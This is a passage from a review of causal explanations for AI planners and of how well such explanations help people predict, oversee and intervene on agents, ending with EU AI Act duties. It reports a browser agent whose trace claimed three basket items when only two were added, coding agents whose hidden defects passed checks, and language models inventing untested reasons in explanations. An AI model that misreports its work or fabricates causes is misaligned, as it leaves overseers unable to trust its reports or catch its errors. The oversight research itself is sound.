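With four comparisons, the corrected significance level was 0.0125. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects any difference in how ratings are distributed, so the result does not show that drivers or passengers liked V-type explanations more. Pooling the ratings is also a weakness, because each person rated about six V-type explanations and ratings from the same person tend to be alike, which makes the p-value too small. The result is a reason to repeat the study rather than to design different explanations for drivers.

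Nashed and colleagues suggest that V-type explanations, which mention future states, may make the car seem more like an agent with intentions. That might matter more to someone deciding whether to take over, but the study did not test this.

The most common response to all the questions was "somewhat agree". Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were correlated (0.64 to 0.69 overall). The researchers conclude that people still distinguish between the three, since an explanation that increased understanding did not always increase trust as much or seem as necessary. But correlations this high could also arise if many people formed one general impression and used it for all three answers.

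The drivers also said whether they would take over after seeing each explanation. F-type explanations led to the fewest requests to take over in all three scenarios, and R-type explanations seemed to lead to the most. Whether fewer requests are a success depends on whether the car was driving well.

Preferences in both studies were similar across age, gender, use of technology and how often people drove. Nashed and colleagues take this as a reason to expect the results to hold in many settings. That is a broad conclusion to draw from people watching short clips on a screen. The researchers acknowledge that the simulations were unrealistic and that self-reported trust is a weak measure.

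### Putting the causes into words

A template's main advantage is that it can't add a cause the search did not find, but it produces the same stiff sentence for everyone. A language model could adapt the wording to the question and the listener, though it might also add reasons that merely sound right.

Suppose the search finds that the car moved left rather than braking because the left lane was empty. A language model might write, "I moved left because the lane was clear, so you'll arrive sooner and the car behind won't have to brake." This sentence gives three reasons, but the program has tested only the first.

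The new reasons may be true. If the search covered only state factors, it could not have found a reward for saving time. The program can test this reason by removing that reward and planning again. If the car now brakes instead of moving left, saving time was a cause, and the sentence can keep it. The program can test the other reason by removing the car behind and planning again. If the planner still chooses to move left, and a fuller search finds no situation in which the car behind makes a difference, the sentence should not mention that car.

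Small words can also add claims. "I had to move left" implies that there was no alternative, although braking was available and worth 6. "The truck slowed down, so I was only 2 seconds behind it" presents two separate facts as cause and effect. Both sentences would pass a check only for new facts.

A sensible approach is to use the search to find the causes and the language model to phrase them. A second program can then pick out the causal claims in the text and reject or test any that the search did not find. That program will probably need a language model too, and will miss some claims, so it would help to show the tested causes below the text. To measure how often a model adds causes, one could give it many scenes containing plausible but irrelevant facts, such as a car close behind, and count how often these appear as reasons.

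## Whether explanations help people predict and oversee a planner

Even a true and well-worded explanation may help a supervisor with one task but not with others. Someone responsible for the delivery robot may need to predict which path it will take, work out its goal, spot a fault in its planning, decide when to take over, or judge afterwards whether a trip failed because of a poor decision or bad luck. The explanation "Because the ground was dry" makes tomorrow's route easier to predict, but it won't help anyone notice that the wheels are worn.

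### Testing what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do. Studies commonly ask participants how satisfied or confident they feel, but the answers are opinions that can shift with the wording of a question, and they don't show whether the explanation achieved its purpose. Gyevnar and Towers propose tests with right and wrong answers for debugging an agent, and measures of joint performance for working alongside one.

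| Task | Measure | What the explanation must not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Share of correct predictions | The next action |
| Recognise the goal | Share of correct choices from a list | The goal |
| Find a change that would alter the action | Share of correct changes | That change |
| Work with the agent | Joint score, conflicts, time taken | – |

The problem in the last column affects causal explanations because they often contain one of the answers. An R-type explanation, which cites rewards, more or less names the goal. An F-type explanation, which cites state factors, comes close to naming a change that would alter the action. A high score on the matching test would therefore show only that people can read the explanation. Measures of joint performance avoid this problem, but a team can also do well without any explanation.

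Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since the answers to some of these tests are easy to guess. They would also keep the subjective questions, because people may not adopt a tool whose explanations they dislike. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy also shows whether an explanation has made them confident in something false, which can be worse than having no explanation.

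### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested prediction with their StarCraft II explanations, which trace an action's effects through to the agent's goal. They divided 120 people evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could ask why it took an action or why it did not take another, and they received one of these:

- causal explanations, with the relevant part of the causal graph;
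- a more detailed version, whose graph also included the agent's smallest individual actions;
- sentences stating that an action was likely to increase a certain variable, based on a template by Khan and colleagues.

Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Group | Average score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
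|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.2 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 9.0 | 0.930 |
| No explanation | 8.5 | – |

The causal explanations raised prediction scores by about 2.4 points, or slightly more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. They also raised scores more than the relevant-variable sentences did (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version were not significantly higher than with no explanation, but they were not significantly lower than with the standard version either, so the study doesn't show that adding detail makes predictions worse.

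People were reluctant to say they didn't know. Madumal and colleagues repeated the analysis with 0 points for "I don't know", and the average scores hardly changed. This implies that people chose that answer in less than 1% of the 960 predictions, although those without explanations got nearly half of their predictions wrong.

Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, more sufficiently detailed and more satisfying than the relevant-variable sentences. Those who saw causal explanations could predict the agent better, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than the relevant-variable group or the group without explanations did.

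Trust did not rise significantly either, on any of four questions about whether the agent was predictable, reliable, safe and worthy of confidence. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, it is good that people did not trust it more.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning the game rather than learning about this agent, because participants rated their experience of StarCraft II at 2 out of 5 on average and the explanations described how things in the game affect each other. Adding a group that received the causal graph of the game, but no explanations of the agent's actions, would help to separate these two effects.

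In a second study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compared these causal explanations with distal ones, which also name a later action that the current one makes possible. Each of 90 people saw three StarCraft II scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and made four predictions per scenario. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
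|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the enemy's base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two figures for one of the cells.)

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they significantly beat the older causal explanations only in the building task. The causal explanations did worse than in the first study. They significantly beat no explanation only in the first scenario (p = 0.019), and that test treats each person's four predictions as independent. A t-test on the same comparison gives p = 0.056.

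The large gain in the building task may not show that people understood why the agent acted as it did. The researchers asked people what they themselves would do next to help the agent, and a distal explanation, which names an action that comes later in the plan, may have come close to telling them the answer. Such a hint would still be useful to a teammate. People also liked distal explanations best in this task, where 42% gave them the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% for the causal ones.

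### Recognising the goal

Single predictions are of limited use to someone supervising an agent that takes thousands of actions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts these pills make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

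The 100 participants each answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. Each question showed a moment of play with an explanation, and the participant picked one of the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Towers and colleagues do not describe any of the methods as using a causal model.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Felt understanding (1–5) |
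|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that learned to lose lives. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. With the highlighted image, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the neural network relied on different parts of the screen for each goal than people expected.

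How well people felt they understood the goal was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood it almost as well from a description of the next action as from the video, but they were right about half as often with the description. Showing people the expected rewards ranked last in ratings of understanding but second in accuracy, so a developer who chose between these methods by ratings alone would have discarded the second most accurate one.

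With the video, people's more confident answers were more often right. Accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, leaving aside five answers marked "very unconfident". With the next-action descriptions, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 28% of those 220 were right. Perhaps people can judge their own accuracy only when the explanation contains something relevant to the question.

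The study had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. It also had no group without explanations, although the next-action description is close to a baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. Adding an F-type causal method would be a natural next step. An explanation such as "It turned left because the ghost on the right was edible" does not state the agent's goal, but it should help people infer it.

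### Finding faults and reviewing finished work

A list of causes can reveal a badly designed reward, as it did for the robot that kept returning for repairs, but Nashed and colleagues did not test whether engineers would notice the flaw. The experiments below come closer to testing whether people can find faults. They involve agents built on language models, and none tested causal explanations, but they show the obstacles that any explanation for a supervisor has to overcome.

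Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the checks provided. Participants had been warned in the introduction that these checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

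Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the code worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, 10 rated their checking higher for the one they caught. So it may be more useful to ask supervisors what they checked than how sure they are. People also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, although part of that time must have gone into fixing it.

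A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

People can also review an agent's work through a *trace*, a record of its steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant wanted three items in an online shopping basket. According to the trace, the agent had added all three, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. A true explanation of why the agent chose those items would not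 have exposed this error, because the agent made it while carrying out the plan.

In the second study, people used one of three summaries of the agent's work to judge whether its answer to a question was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent's process was reasonable.

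The third study compared the existing interface with a new one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | +0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | +0.85 |

These effects are imprecise because only 12 people took part. But reviewing faster, with almost the same accuracy and more confidence when they miss errors, is a bad combination for supervisors.

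Many reviewers do not read the whole record. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). An explanation that helps only readers who study it carefully may do little for such reviewers.

### Deciding when to take over

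Taking over has a cost, so a supervisor should not do it whenever the agent is less than perfect. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, add this choice to an MDP. At each step, a person may pay a cost $c$ and control the agent for $h$ steps. If we ignore later takeovers, this is worthwhile when

$$V^{\text{takeover}}(s) - c > V^{\text{agent}}(s)$$

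where the two values are the expected rewards from state $s$ with and without the takeover.

Suppose a supervisor can take over our robot and send it down the long path, which is worth 6, but taking over subtracts 1, leaving $6 - 1 = 5$. On dry ground the short path is worth 7, so the supervisor should leave the robot alone. But if worn wheels have lowered its real chance of success to 0.4, the short path is worth only 4, and the supervisor should step in. "Because the ground was dry" is a true explanation in both cases, so it does not help the supervisor tell them apart. "Because I estimated the chance of success at above 0.6" is more useful, because a supervisor who knows about the wheels can see that the estimate is wrong.

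This case seems the best argument for giving supervisors causal explanations, which identify the assumptions a decision depends on. The supervisor may have independent knowledge of those assumptions. The case also suggests that the explanation people like best may not be the one a supervisor needs. In the driving studies, people preferred explanations that cited state factors to those that cited probabilities, but here the probability reveals the fault.

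Menkes and colleagues tested summaries of an agent's behaviour rather than this kind of explanation. They argue that explaining every state in real time may not be feasible, so they show people a summary beforehand. Their program selects five recorded episodes from which another program could best learn to predict the agent's actions. In a simulated highway task, the agent drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. After watching a summary, 160 participants saw pairs of scenes and chose the one in which they would take over.

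People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). This is evidence that information about an agent's policy can improve decisions about when to intervene. But Menkes and colleagues do not describe a group without a summary, so the difference may have arisen because poor summaries made people's choices worse, not because good ones improved them. Participants also had to take over in one scene of each pair, so the study tested whether they knew where the agent was weak, but not whether they would have intervened too often or too rarely.

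Without explanations, people seem to intervene when they can see that a robot is struggling. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised simulated ones during training, and they tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. When scored with a fully trained policy, their action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. A supervisor who waits for a robot to stall will miss one that is moving smoothly towards the wrong place, and even a well-timed intervention may not help.

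Explanations can also distract supervisors from the agent's actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Supervision helped people avoid some of the manipulation, even when they did not recognise it. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions.

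Involving people earlier may not solve this. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Better supervisors or more confident ones

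A plausible reason can make people accept a bad decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, notes that studies have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. In the studies it describes, an AI system gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it.

Research on one-off advice also suggests possible remedies. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), giving people reasons for or against a recommendation, depending on how much they trusted the system, reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. Making people pause when their trust was high also helped, but when their trust was low, showing them a message that the AI was thinking did not help.

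These results may not apply to a planner. Someone who receives one recommendation can compare it with their own judgement before anything happens, but a supervisor of a moving car has to follow a plan in progress, and a ten-second pause could be dangerous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point in reply to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People evaluate the results a search engine returns, but they have to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of several steps.

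There is some evidence that people misplace their trust in agents that plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used language-model agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out where necessary, but people too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible. A plan can reassure people in the same way as a causal explanation, though it is not one.

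In the StarCraft study, explanations improved people's predictions without significantly raising their trust, which is evidence against the view that explanations mainly raise confidence. But the participants were predicting an agent's normal behaviour. A supervisor is most useful when the agent is about to make a mistake, and the browser study found almost no improvement in those cases. The two findings are consistent if explanations mostly teach people what an agent usually does. That makes the agent easier to predict, but it can also make a faulty decision look sensible.

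Both views could even be right about the same explanation. Suppose that one decision in ten is faulty, and that supervisors respond as follows:

| | Faulty decisions overridden | Sound decisions overridden | Wrong responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| With explanation | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |

The explanation halves the number of wrong responses, mainly because people stop interfering with good decisions. But they also miss more faults, 7 per 100 decisions instead of 6. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless override, the total harm per 100 decisions rises from the equivalent of 138 needless overrides to 144.5. If an experiment reported only overall accuracy, readers would conclude that the explanation helps, despite this increase in harm.

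Experiments on oversight should therefore include both sound and faulty decisions, with and without explanations, and report override rates separately for sound and faulty decisions. They should also vary the type of fault, because a causal explanation has a good chance of exposing a false assumption that the supervisor can check, such as the state of the robot's wheels, but is unlikely to expose something the planner's model omits, such as a fallen tree. For now, the case that causal explanations help people predict what a planner will do is reasonably good, but the case that they help people catch its mistakes rests mostly on argument.

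### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant duties. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

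- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system from the list of high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

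The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original starting date, 2 August 2026, has passed. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect until the rules for classifying them apply.

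Article 14 mostly does not cover the automated car, because the Act leaves vehicles to their own safety legislation. A better example is a planner that dispatches ambulances. Suppose a man breaks his hip. The planner keeps the nearest ambulance free in case of a more urgent call and recommends sending one that is 15 minutes further away. A human dispatcher approves this, and the man later asks why he had to wait.

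A causal search might find that the nearest ambulance would have come if the planner had put his call in a higher category, or had estimated the chance of a more urgent call at below 5%. These causes seem good candidates for the main elements of the decision. He can also use them to challenge it, for example by arguing that his call belonged in the higher category. The Act's preamble states that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which favours causes like these over a general list of important factors. But the Act does not define "main elements", so it is unclear how many causes he could demand.

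The causal search would not explain the system's role in the procedure, which depends on whether the dispatcher would have sent the same ambulance without the recommendation. This is also a causal question, but the planner's model has no variable for the dispatcher. The organisation would need other evidence, such as how often its dispatchers reject recommendations and what information they see when they decide.

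Article 14 is harder to satisfy with explanations because it is about what overseers are able to do. A list of causes may help a dispatcher interpret a recommendation, but it does not ensure that the dispatcher will notice a faulty one in time to reject it. A provider could test whether dispatchers can do this by mixing faulty recommendations into a realistic exercise and counting how many they catch, since high ratings for the explanations would not be enough to show it.
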